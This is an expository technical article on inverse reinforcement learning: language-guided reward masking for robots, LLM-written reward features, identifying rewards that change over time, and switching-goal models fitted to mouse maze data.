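The first term is the usual maximum-entropy loss. In the second term, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its jth number. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the penalty for relevant numbers. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

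In the table example, the mask for "stay away from my laptop" is 0 for the person's position. Moving the person by a random amount changes the second reward by 0.5 on average and leaves the first unchanged. Both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so the first has the lower total loss once the penalty is added. For any linear reward, the average penalty on a masked number is λ/2 times the absolute value of its weight. This is the lasso penalty from statistics, applied only to the masked numbers.

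The mask doesn't rule out every wrong reward. As in the earlier example, the robot could still learn to avoid the laptop's usual spot instead of the laptop itself. This is because that reward depends only on the hand's position, which the mask has to keep.

### Simulated preferences and wrong masks

The simulated people cared about up to five features: the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Each feature had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the all-zero case. Hwang and colleagues trained one network on 40 of these and then fine-tuned it on 30 others, with ten demonstrations per preference in the main comparison. The score was the win rate, the share of pairs of unseen paths that the learned reward ranked correctly. The test paths had objects in new arrangements.

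The two competing methods were LC-RL and explicit masking. LC-RL gives the network the instruction as an input but doesn't use a mask. Explicit masking sets every number marked 0 to zero before the network receives it. The researchers tested each masking method with correct masks and with masks from the language model.

Masked IRL performed up to 15% better than earlier language-conditioned methods while using up to 4.7 times less data, the latter figure coming from the comparison with LC-RL. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes the 15% as how much more often the method identified preferences correctly. Explicit masking needed at most a third more data than Masked IRL, so much of the saving seems to come simply from having a good mask.

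Masked IRL generalised well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, but its network was shared across 40 preferences and so learned from 200 demonstrations in total. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with five demonstrations from one person and no data from anyone else.

With masks from the language model, explicit masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while Masked IRL kept its lead over LC-RL. If a mask keeps an irrelevant number, the network treats that number as ordinary IRL would, and the demonstrations may still show that it doesn't matter. If a mask drops a relevant number, such as the laptop's position, explicit masking deletes the information, and more demonstrations can't restore it. Masked IRL's penalty only discourages the network from using the number. If two out of ten masks wrongly drop the laptop, the average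 penalty for using its position is a fifth of what it would be if all ten did, so the demonstrations can more easily outweigh it.

### Working out what "stay away" refers to

People often leave out part of an instruction. To recover the missing part, Hwang and colleagues give a second language model (GPT-5) the vague instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two endpoints. For example, if the instruction is "stay away", the shortest path goes over the laptop, and the demonstration goes round it without moving any farther from the person, the model should return "stay away from the laptop". If the demonstration avoids two objects, the model can return two instructions, and each becomes a separate training example. The clarified instruction replaces the original in both the mask prompt and the reward network's input.

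The test covered six preferences: staying close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. The vague instructions left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The model's answers included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. If the two kinds of vagueness were equally common, a single random guess would be right about 42% of the time.

| Instruction | Precision of mask | Recall of mask |
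|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps. Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers, but it also made the masks slightly more likely to drop a relevant one. This would happen if the model sometimes named the wrong object. Clear instructions never led to a dropped relevant number here, but each concerned only one feature, so masks for instructions about four or five features may be worse.

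On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than LC-RL with vague ones. This difference reflects both masking and clarification, and it is somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round.

### Twelve hundred demonstrations on a real arm

For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. MIT AeroAstro reports 50 demonstrations, but that is apparently the number of preferences. The robot then had to follow instructions for preferences that were not in its training data, without new demonstrations.

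Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to choose a path from a fixed set, then measured regret, which is how much less true reward that path earned than the best path in the set. Masked IRL's average regret was 59.4% lower than LC-RL's with correct masks and 44.8% lower with masks from the language model. Regret is better evidence than the win rate because it measures the consequences of the robot's choices. Masked IRL's rewards also changed less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant numbers, but the training loss penalises that kind of change, so this mostly confirms that training worked.

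### A stove that matters only when it is hot

Each pair of demonstration and instruction has a single mask, which applies to every state along the path. This is a problem when a feature matters in only some of those states. Suppose the state also records a stove's heat h and position, and the true reward is h·d, where d is the hand's distance from the stove.

If the instruction is just "stay away from the stove", the language model may mark heat as irrelevant. Where d = 1, adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to the heat changes the correct reward by 0.5 on average. With λ = 10, the penalty is 5 for each such state. A reward of d alone avoids this penalty because it ignores heat, so training pushes the network towards treating hot and cold stoves alike.

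If the mask keeps both heat and the stove's position, the network can learn the correct reward. But the rewards d, h·d and (1 − h)·d then all have the same masking penalty, so the mask doesn't help choose between them. The network has to learn how heat and distance interact from the demonstrations, and a flexible network can overfit when there are only a few, as on Objectworld. A fixed mask can therefore allow a feature to matter only in some states, but it can't specify which ones.

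One partial solution is to use different masks for different demonstrations. The language model could mark the stove's position as irrelevant when the stove is off and relevant when it is on, while keeping heat in both masks. This works if the heat stays the same throughout a demonstration. If the stove warms up halfway through, the mask has to vary from state to state, with mⱼ(s) in place of mⱼ in the loss. The penalty requires only states, not demonstrated actions, so the network could even learn from invented states that a cold stove is irrelevant. Unlike calibrated features, a mask of zeros and ones still couldn't express that a warm stove matters less than a hot one.

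The experiments don't test any of this. MIT CSAIL's *Masked IRL* project page confirms that every simulated true reward was a linear combination of the five features. Which features mattered depended on the instruction and never on the state.

### Features and rewards written as code

A language model can also write new features as code. In Peng and colleagues' ALGAE, the model compares a demonstration with the best path under the robot's current reward. It names one feature that could explain the difference and writes a program to compute it. Maximum-entropy IRL then fits a weight to each feature, and the process repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

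With three demonstrations per task on a real four-legged robot, ALGAE outperformed a language model that proposed both the features and their weights. In simulated tests with objects in new places, ALGAE scored 0.93 on avoiding a laptop, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. The language model alone scored 0.61, and a reward learned from the raw state scored 0.38. But on keeping away from a person, ALGAE and the language model alone both scored 0.53. ALGAE also used the true features to decide when to stop, which a real user couldn't provide.

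ALGAE's reward is linear in its features, but a feature can be nonlinear, such as the product of heat and distance, and the prompt for the four-legged robot allowed such features. Code could therefore express the hot-stove rule that a fixed mask can't, if the language model generated the right feature. Peng and colleagues did not test a feature that matters only in some contexts, and they note that ALGAE works only when the language model's prior assumptions match what the person wants.

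*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a newer method, FLEX, in which a person watches the robot and types a correction. The language model can then add a feature, but it can also generalise an existing one (from laptops to all electronics, for instance) or delete an irrelevant one. Demonstrations still determine the features' weights.

The table below shows average scores on a simulated grid, on the same 0-to-1 scale, grouped by the kind of edit each test required. The "Mask only" method starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones.

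| Method | Add | Generalise | Remove | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Mask only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One unstructured request to the language model | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

One of FLEX's test sequences shows how a wrong reward can go unnoticed. The robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, and a phone is lying in the same place. The robot avoids both, so the person sees nothing to correct. When someone removes the laptop, the robot no longer avoids the phone. The person then types "Don't spill on my phone too", and FLEX broadens the laptop feature to cover all electronics. The language model can do this from one sentence because the preference is common. FLEX is less reliable for unusual personal preferences, and it ignores what a correction such as "stay even further away" implies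 about weights.

FLEX can remove the stove feature if someone says the stove is off. But the edit lasts until the next correction, so the person would have to correct it again when the stove is back on. A feature that included heat would make the second correction unnecessary.

In other methods, the language model writes the whole reward as a program, which can include conditions. The programs in Xu and colleagues' method, described earlier, estimate both progress and the current stage of the task, so a term can apply only in certain stages. The method uses three of the five demonstrations to set the program's numbers and all five to help choose between programs. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network, the network tracked progress slightly better on the original tasks (a correlation of 0.99, against 0.97 for the program) but was worse at ranking successful, partly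 successful and random attempts (0.60 against 0.80).

However, the search gives higher scores to programs whose progress estimate rises steadily during the demonstrations. A program that ignored the stove could score as well as one that accounted for it, as long as its estimate rose along the demonstrated detour. The method is therefore better suited to learning how to complete a task than to learning how a person prefers it done.

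*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses no task description. A language model repeatedly revises reward programs so that they score expert states high and other states low. In simulated maze tasks, it used eight expert runs and eight negative examples per task. GRACE can also train an agent on the current reward and add the agent's runs to the negative examples, which can expose a reward that the agent satisfies without doing the task. In the table example, though, an agent trained in the original room would cross at the right edge under either reward. Its runs could reveal the difference between the rewards only if the laptop or the person moved.

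## What behaviour can reveal about a reward that changes over time

A person who sets off for the kitchen and then turns back may have changed their mind, run short of time, remembered that the kettle is broken or given in to a distraction. Only a change of mind alters the reward, but a learner that lets the reward vary from step to step can explain all four cases as changes in the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study which assumptions let a learner recover a changing reward from behaviour.

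### A reward that fits any behaviour

Suppose a task lasts T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1, and the person's policy π_t can differ at each step. The person follows the maximum-entropy model, so

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)), where Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′)].

As before, V_t(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q_t) over all actions. Nothing counts after the end, so V_T = 0. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and rearranging gives

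r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[V_{t+1}(s′)] + V_t(s).

An observer can estimate π_t but doesn't see V_t. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that the value-function ambiguity described earlier also applies here. Any function ν_t can replace V_t if it has the right terminal value, which here is ν_T = 0.

To see why, we can choose any numbers for ν and let the formula define the reward. At the last step, Q is log π + ν. The action probabilities add up to 1, so the value V, which is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over actions, equals ν. Then exp(Q − V) gives back the observed policy. The same calculation then works for each earlier step.

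Every choice of ν thus gives a reward that fits the behaviour exactly. The simplest choice, ν = 0, sets each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward fits a skilled cook and someone who flips a coin at every step equally well, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the reward is right or that the person wants anything.

In Shehab and colleagues' experiments, a grid with 25 cells, five actions and 50 steps has 6,250 unknown rewards. The policy gives 5,000 independent equations, so 1,250 degrees of freedom remain.

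### Two choices with the same change in odds

Some changes in behaviour do force a change in the reward. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between tea and coffee, and the choice has no effect on anything later. At first they favour tea by 4:1, and later they favour coffee by 4:1. There is only one state, so the terms with ν are the same for both drinks and cancel:

r_t(tea) − r_t(coffee) = log(π_t(tea) / π_t(coffee)).

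This is 1.39 at first and −1.39 later, whatever ν is. If the model of the person is right, the reward must have changed.

Suppose an office worker has two steps left of a lunch break. At each step they can rest at their desk, for a reward of 0, or walk to a café, for a reward of −log 4 ≈ −1.39. Once there, they sit for the remaining step, for a reward of log 20 ≈ 3.00. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

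At the last step, walking has a reward of −1.39 and leaves no time to sit, so the odds are 4:1 against it. At the first step, walking is worth 3.00 − 1.39 = 1.61. Resting is worth 0.22, the value of still having a choice at the last step. Walking is therefore worth 1.39 more than resting, and the odds are 4:1 in its favour. The odds flip exactly as they did for tea and coffee, even though the reward here is constant.

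A learner that sets ν to 0 would conclude instead that the worker liked walking at first and then went off it:

| Step | Chance of walking | Walking minus resting, constant reward | Walking minus resting, ν = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| Last | 20% | −1.39 | −1.39 |

Both rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, but they make different predictions if the café is locked and the walk leads straight back to the desk. The worker then sets off at the first step 20% of the time with the constant reward, but still 80% of the time with the other.

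If the learner knows that the reward is constant, it can use the change in behaviour near the deadline to infer that reward. The last step shows that walking is worth 1.39 less than resting. The odds at the first step are 4:1 in favour of walking, so starting the last step in the café must be worth 2.77 more than starting it at the desk. Since starting it at the desk is worth 0.22 more than resting, sitting in the café is worth 3.00 more than resting.

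*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives the general conditions for recovering a reward that doesn't change over time, up to an added constant, from a task with a deadline. If actions have deterministic outcomes, it is enough that the person can stay in the starting state, can reach every other state within d moves, and has at least d + 1 steps. The café example meets these conditions with d = 1.

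With three steps left, the learner can also test whether the reward is constant. If it is, the reward recovered from the last two steps implies a 94% chance that the worker sets off at the first of the three. If the worker sets off at that step only half the time, no constant reward fits all three steps.

### Finding the fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues' first assumption is that the reward changes rarely. They look for a reward that explains the policy with the fewest switches, which are steps where the reward differs from that of the previous step. This gives one switch for the tea drinker and none for the office worker.

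Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task:

1. Take the last step and find a reward that explains it.
2. Extend the interval to earlier steps for as long as a single reward can explain all of it. Each check asks whether a set of linear equations has a solution.
3. When no single reward works any more, record a switch and start a new interval there.
4. Repeat until the first step.

The algorithm finds where an interval starts by halving the range of candidates with each check, rather than trying every possible starting point. A 50-step task therefore needs about six checks per switch.

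A method that makes each interval as long as possible could in principle run into trouble later, if its choice of reward for one interval made an earlier interval harder to explain. That can't happen here. Suppose one reward explains an interval, but the values at its end differ by some function d from those the next interval requires. Add d(s) − γE[d(s′)] to the reward at every step of the interval, and d to every value. The additions cancel in Q − V, so the policy is unchanged, the reward is still constant, and the values at the end now match. (Shehab and colleagues' printed proof changes the reward only at the interval's last step, which would break its constancy. Shifting every step repairs the argument.)

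No other solution therefore has fewer switches. If another solution's last switch came earlier than the algorithm's, one reward would have to explain a stretch that no single reward can explain. Its last switch must therefore come at the same step or later. The same argument applies to the second-last switch and each one before it, so the other solution needs at least as many switches to reach the start.

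If a recording stops while the person still expects future reward, the learner doesn't know the values at the end, so it can't tell a reward from the same reward shifted by d. But the same shift applies to every interval, so the smallest number of switches doesn't change, and behaviour can still show that the reward must have changed even when it can't show what the reward was.

### A few features with changing weights

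A reward that drifts slightly at every step has as many switches as steps, so the first assumption doesn't suit it. Shehab and colleagues' second assumption is that the reward is always a weighted sum of the same few features, with weights that can change at every step. The learner has to find both the features and the weights.

The rewards at each time step form one column of a matrix. If two features are enough, every column is a weighted sum of the same two columns, and the matrix has rank 2. The smallest number of features that can explain the behaviour is therefore the lowest rank among all the reward matrices that fit it.

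Minimising rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure the strength of the independent patterns that make up the matrix, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Replacing this count with a sum of sizes makes the problem convex, as the lasso penalty does for weights. Unlike the backward algorithm, this method doesn't guarantee the simplest solution.

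The features are also not unique. If "at home" and "at the water" explain the rewards, so do their sum and difference. Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which nobody could do for a real person, because the true features would be unknown.

### Millions of runs on a small grid

So far the learner has known the policy exactly. With demonstrations, it has to estimate the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state at each step. Small errors in these counts would make almost every step look like a switch. Shehab and colleagues therefore replace each equation with a range. After n observations of a state at a given step, the error in an action's estimated probability p is at most

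ε = √(log(2/(1 − δ)) / 2n)

with confidence δ, and the error in log p is at most about ε/(p − ε). The learner then looks for the simplest reward that fits some policy within these ranges.

The ranges narrow slowly. At the confidence level in the switching experiment, δ = 0.9999, it takes about 15,000 observations of the same state at the same step to bring the bound on log p down to 0.1 for an action with probability p = 20%. If a person visits 25 cells equally often, collecting that many observations takes about 375,000 runs.

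In the experiment, the reward on a 5 × 5 grid changed at five random points during 50 steps. Each cell-action pair started with a random reward between 0 and 1, and each change added another random amount. The score below compares the recovered intervals with the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random intervals.

| Runs observed | Match with true intervals | Switches found (true number 5) |
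|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |

With less data, the algorithm missed switches but never reported too many, so finding no switch is weak evidence that the reward was constant. The test was hard because the rewards had no pattern and the changes were fairly small. A switch from seeking water to going home should take less data to detect, especially if the algorithm is told in advance that only a few places matter.

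*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) shows how much easier it is to learn a changing reward when the learner knows the switch times. Ng and Russell's earlier method fits a single fixed reward, so it fails on behaviour with conflicting goals. If a person goes left on one visit to a cell and right on the next, the method's inequalities may have no solution except a trivial one, such as a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues adapted the method by fitting a separate reward to each stretch between switches. In their test, a simulated snake chased 48 rewards one after another on a 48 × 48 grid, and the adapted method located all of them from 2,022 actions, about 42 per reward.

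However, each switch occurred when the snake reached its reward, so knowing the switch times was almost enough to locate the rewards. A simple rule that picked the snake's last position before each switch should work about as well. That rule would be little help in finding the goal of a person who changes their mind halfway there.

Shehab and colleagues tested their second assumption with a reward for being at home and another for being at the water, whose weights drifted at random. They learned the reward from the exact policy on an open grid, then used it to predict behaviour on two altered grids. One had barriers, and the other had cells that held the agent in place 80% of the time. Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better:

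| Source of the predictions | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Shehab and colleagues' reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Earlier method with drifting weights | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Fixed reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

Their reward closed 94% of the gap between copying the old policy and knowing the true reward on the first grid, and 73% on the second. The fixed reward did worse than copying on both grids, even though it had the true features. The earlier method, designed for animal behaviour, also did worse than copying on the grid with barriers.

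This experiment tests whether the learned reward works in a new place when the reward changes at the same steps. If the agent wants water from step 20 because it has become thirsty, the learned reward makes it want water from step 20 on every grid. But an agent that tires sooner on sticky ground would want water earlier. The method learns when the reward changed but not why, so it also can't predict the reward at step 51.

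### When the person is still learning

The formula assumes that the person already knows what their actions lead to. Suppose someone has swapped the labels on the tea and coffee urns, and the person notices after a few cups. The ratio of their label choices then flips from 4:1 to 1:4, although they still want the same drink.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates people who learn while they demonstrate. These people start by estimating the value of every action as zero, update their estimates after each run, and are more likely to choose actions with higher estimates. For each candidate reward, the observer works out what the person would have learned from the runs so far, then calculates how probable their next run would be.

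The main test used a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two rewarding cells, each worth between 0 and 4. The observer started by giving each of the 25 candidate rewards a 4% probability. When it wrongly assumed that a learner had a fixed policy, it gave the true reward a probability only slightly above 4% after 181 runs. The opposite mistake, assuming that someone with a fixed policy was learning, was about as harmful.

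The early runs misled the observer most, because the learner hadn't yet settled on a policy. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. The observer could also do well without knowing exactly how the learner learned. In one case, the simulated learner's setting was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% when it assumed any setting from 0 to 0.8.

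An observer with the right model can infer more about preferences from a learner than from an expert. Suppose pressing either of two buttons gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who presses the left button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they prefer apples, and to try the other button if they prefer bananas.

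The same effect can resolve the ambiguity in the formula. Giles and Chan constructed four rewards that differ only by value-function shifts, so an expert behaves identically under all four. But a learner reacts to the rewards it has just received, which the shifts change. The observer became practically certain of the true reward within 500 runs when watching the less noisy of two simulated learners.

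Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, apply this idea to programs that learn by adjusting a neural network. After each action, the program changes the network's weights in a direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward, so the reward can be inferred from the change in the policy. An observer sees only the actions, so Sivakumar and colleagues group successive runs in batches of 15, train a copy of the policy on each batch, and infer the reward from the differences between copies.

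On a 7 × 7 grid with 5,000 runs, a new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original. The first 750 runs were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. But the method requires knowing the learning rate and the update rule, and nobody knows these for a person. The method was also sensitive to the size of the copied network, and doubling the hidden units from 16 to 32 lowered the average to 46.9.

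Shehab and colleagues' method would fit Sivakumar and colleagues' data with a series of changing rewards, and the formula guarantees that one exists. Preferring few reward switches doesn't show which explanation is right, because a sudden discovery looks like a single switch.

### Biases that look like a change of mind

A bias can also reverse a person's choices while their reward stays the same. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over the first days of waiting and slowly after that. A common version divides the reward by 1 plus the number of days. Suppose a person can have a reward of 6 on day 10 or a reward of 10 on day 11:

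| Day of the decision | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.55 | 0.83 | The 10 |
| Day 10 | 6.00 | 5.00 | The 6 |

With an ordinary discount factor, each extra day of waiting multiplies a reward by γ, so the person's preference between two delayed rewards never reverses as they get closer. If the preference did reverse between day 0 and day 10, a learner that assumes ordinary discounting would infer that the person's reward had changed.

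*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated this and several other biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. It found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than keeping the initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person on a grid heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The learner then concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the bigger one.

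In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough to avoid most of the damage, even if the observer had its strength wrong. Like learning, a bias can be informative if the observer models it correctly. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, which gave the observer about half the information it needed to identify the reward. These results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the bias, so they don't show how well an observer could identify a real person's bias.

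Behaviour alone can't identify the bias, because someone who tends to choose the best option under one reward behaves exactly like someone who tends to choose the worst under the opposite reward. Nobody takes the second explanation seriously, but ruling it out requires an assumption about people.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Because the explanations predict different behaviour in other situations, an experimenter can often separate them by changing the situation:

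| Possible cause | Change to the situation | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Give the person more time | The earlier behaviour returns |
| Growing skill | Let the person practise first | Most of the change disappears from the recording |
| Corrected belief | Tell the person the facts at the start | The later behaviour appears immediately |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Offer the same choice with a longer delay | The earlier preference returns |

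None of these tests is conclusive. For instance, a person may change their mind while practising, or realise after learning the facts that they want something else.

Comparing people with different levels of patience can also help identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that the behaviour of two people with the same reward but different discount factors usually determines that reward up to an added constant. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varying only the discount factor was enough to do this on a grid with 100 cells. In the café example, a worker who cares only about the present step would set off 20% of the time at both steps. If the learner knows that both workers have the same reward, it can attribute the patient worker's 80% rate of setting off to the time left for sitting in the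 café.

If one person's reward changes over time, such a comparison works only when the reward does not switch between the two observations, and the learner may not know when it switches. If the comparison is between two people, their rewards would have to switch at the same moment.

A more practical option is to ask the person to choose between outcomes they know well, where the choice doesn't affect what happens next. The terms with ν then cancel, as in the first tea and coffee example. If the person gives the same answers on two days but behaves differently in the longer task, the cause is more likely a deadline, a new skill or a new belief than a changed reward. Such questions work for people, but researchers who study animals usually have to rely on assumptions about how often goals change.

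## Mice in a labyrinth: inferring when a goal changes

Researchers have to infer a mouse's goals, and whether it is still thirsty, from where it goes. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides suitable data. Ten thirsty mice explored a maze in the dark for seven hours. The maze forks six times between the entrance and each dead end, which gives 127 nodes. At each node a mouse can turn left, turn right, go back or stay. One of the 64 dead ends had a port that released water at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten mice that were not thirsty explored the maze without a water port.

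The records show where a mouse was but not how thirsty it was, so the learner has to infer thirst from the same movements it has to explain.

Researchers have fitted four IRL models to the movements of these mice. All four explain the movements with a few rewards, such as one for reaching water and one for going home, but they differ in how the mouse switches between rewards. They also assume that the mouse plans as if its current reward will never change, so none can represent a mouse that sets off for water already planning to return home afterwards. The advantage of these restrictions is that the models can't fit every possible behaviour, as a reward that changes without restriction can.

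### From whole trajectories to switches within one

The approach began with *Apprenticeship learning about multiple intentions* (2011), in which Babes and colleagues assumed that each trajectory follows one of several rewards and grouped the trajectories accordingly. The trajectories aren't labeled by group, and the learner needs the groups to infer the rewards, so the method uses expectation-maximization (EM). EM alternates between using the current rewards to estimate the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group and refitting each group's reward, weighting each trajectory by that probability.

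Grouping whole trajectories fails when a mouse runs to the water and then home in the same trajectory. As in the ten-day stove example, a single reward fits such a trajectory far worse than a reward that switches once.

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) allowed such switches in *Inverse reinforcement learning with locally consistent reward functions*. The three more recent models with abrupt switches build on the same idea, while dynamic IRL lets the reward change gradually.

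### Goal maps with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with single decisions. In their model, dynamic IRL, the reward at step t is

r_t(s) = Σₖ αₖ(t) · uₖ(s), where αₖ(t) = αₖ(t − 1) + ε.

Each uₖ is a goal map, which assigns a number to every node, and αₖ(t) is the map's weight at step t. The change ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², so a small σ makes the weights drift smoothly. The learner alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights.

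Goal maps save many parameters. The trajectories averaged about 20 decisions, so a separate reward for each of the 127 nodes at each step would require 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers. Two maps, each with one weight per step, require (127 + 20) × 2 = 294.

For the thirsty mice, the model found a water map and a home map. The water map had the higher weight at first, and home became the most rewarding place after about six seconds. A third map repeated the water map. For the other group, the model found a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in the maze but not home.

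All trajectories share the same weights, so the model assumes that every mouse becomes less thirsty on the same schedule. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select similar trajectories, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. The results describe a typical short trip, and the model can't represent one mouse turning back after five steps and another after fifteen.

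### Abrupt switches by a Markov chain

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaced the drifting weights with abrupt switches. In their model, HIQL, the mouse has exactly one intention zₜ at each step. The reward and the chance of a switch are

reward = r_z(s, a), with z = zₜ,

P(zₜ = j | zₜ₋₁ = i) = Λᵢⱼ.

The table Λ defines a Markov chain, in which the next intention depends only on the present one. If the chance of giving up on water is 5% per step, a mouse keeps seeking it for 20 steps on average. The chance is 5% whether the mouse has just set off or has been searching for 100 steps, so the chain can't represent growing fatigue.

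For the thirsty mice, HIQL found one intention that led straight to the water and another that led back to the entrance. Zhu and colleagues called them "thirsty" and "tired", and the mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than the reverse. HIQL predicted held-out trajectories better than dynamic IRL in both groups of mice, and the researchers took this as evidence that goals change in steps rather than smoothly.

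The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, though. In a simulated gridworld, HIQL predicted better even when each model had only one reward and so couldn't represent any change, so part of its advantage must come from something else. For example, HIQL's rewards can depend on the action as well as the place, and it fits them with a different method.

The models also treat timing differently. Suppose five mice switch from water to home, one after step 4, one after step 5, and so on up to step 8. The share still seeking water falls from 100% to 0 in steps of 20 points. Dynamic IRL has to describe all five with one set of weights, so it shows a gradual change although each mouse switched abruptly. Increasing σ lets the shared weights change faster but doesn't give each mouse its own switching time. This may explain why dynamic IRL improved little when Zhu and colleagues varied σ from 0.01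 to 10 in the gridworld, where the simulated agent switched at random moments.

A fairer test would give each trajectory its own smoothly changing weights and use the same fitting method for both models. Smooth changes in weights and switches between goals should produce different patterns of choices. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two side branches, one for each goal, and no choice affects the next. If its reward is an even blend of the two goals, it has a 50% chance of choosing either branch each time, and the probability that it chooses the same branch six times in a row is about 3%. If it instead has one intention at a time, follows it 95% of the time and has a 5% chance of switching between choices, that probability is at least 57%.

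Smooth and abrupt change can also occur together. Thirst may fall gradually while the mouse pursues one goal at a time, so the goal changes abruptly but the chance of switching changes smoothly. A Markov chain with fixed switching probabilities can't represent this, but a model that takes the mouse's history into account can.

### Switches that depend on place, and rewards that depend on history

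Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, added two such kinds of dependence. Their model, SWIRL, has the equations

reward = r_z(sₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ), with z = zₜ,

P(zₜ₊₁ = j | zₜ = i, sₜ) = Λᵢⱼ(sₜ).

The chance of a switch now depends on where the mouse is, so it can be high at the water port and low elsewhere. The reward depends on the previous node as well as the present one, so arriving at the port can be worth more than staying there. Ke and colleagues tested all four combinations:

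| Version | Switching depends on place | Reward depends on previous node |
|---|---|---|
| I-1, equivalent to HIQL | No | No |
| I-2 | No | Yes |
| S-1, equivalent to Nguyen's model | Yes | No |
| S-2, full SWIRL | Yes | Yes |

In a simulated grid with a home and a water port, only S-2 recovered the true rewards accurately. S-2 was also the only version with the same structure as the model that generated the data, so this result mainly shows that the fitting method works.

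The mice provide a better test. Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's records into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, without first selecting similar ones. Both additions improved predictions on held-out trajectories. With S-2, they found three intentions, which they named water, home and explore. The mice consistently visited the port near the end of a water segment, although the model had no information about the port's location. With the simpler versions, there were some water segments in which the mouse never reached the port.

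The explore reward also matched the rule at the port. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the port was worth 1.0, staying there was worth 0.4, and arriving from elsewhere was worth 0.7. But a reward that remembers only one previous node can't represent the 90-second wait. Once the mouse is two steps away, the reward no longer depends on whether the mouse has just drunk, and only the current intention can carry that information.

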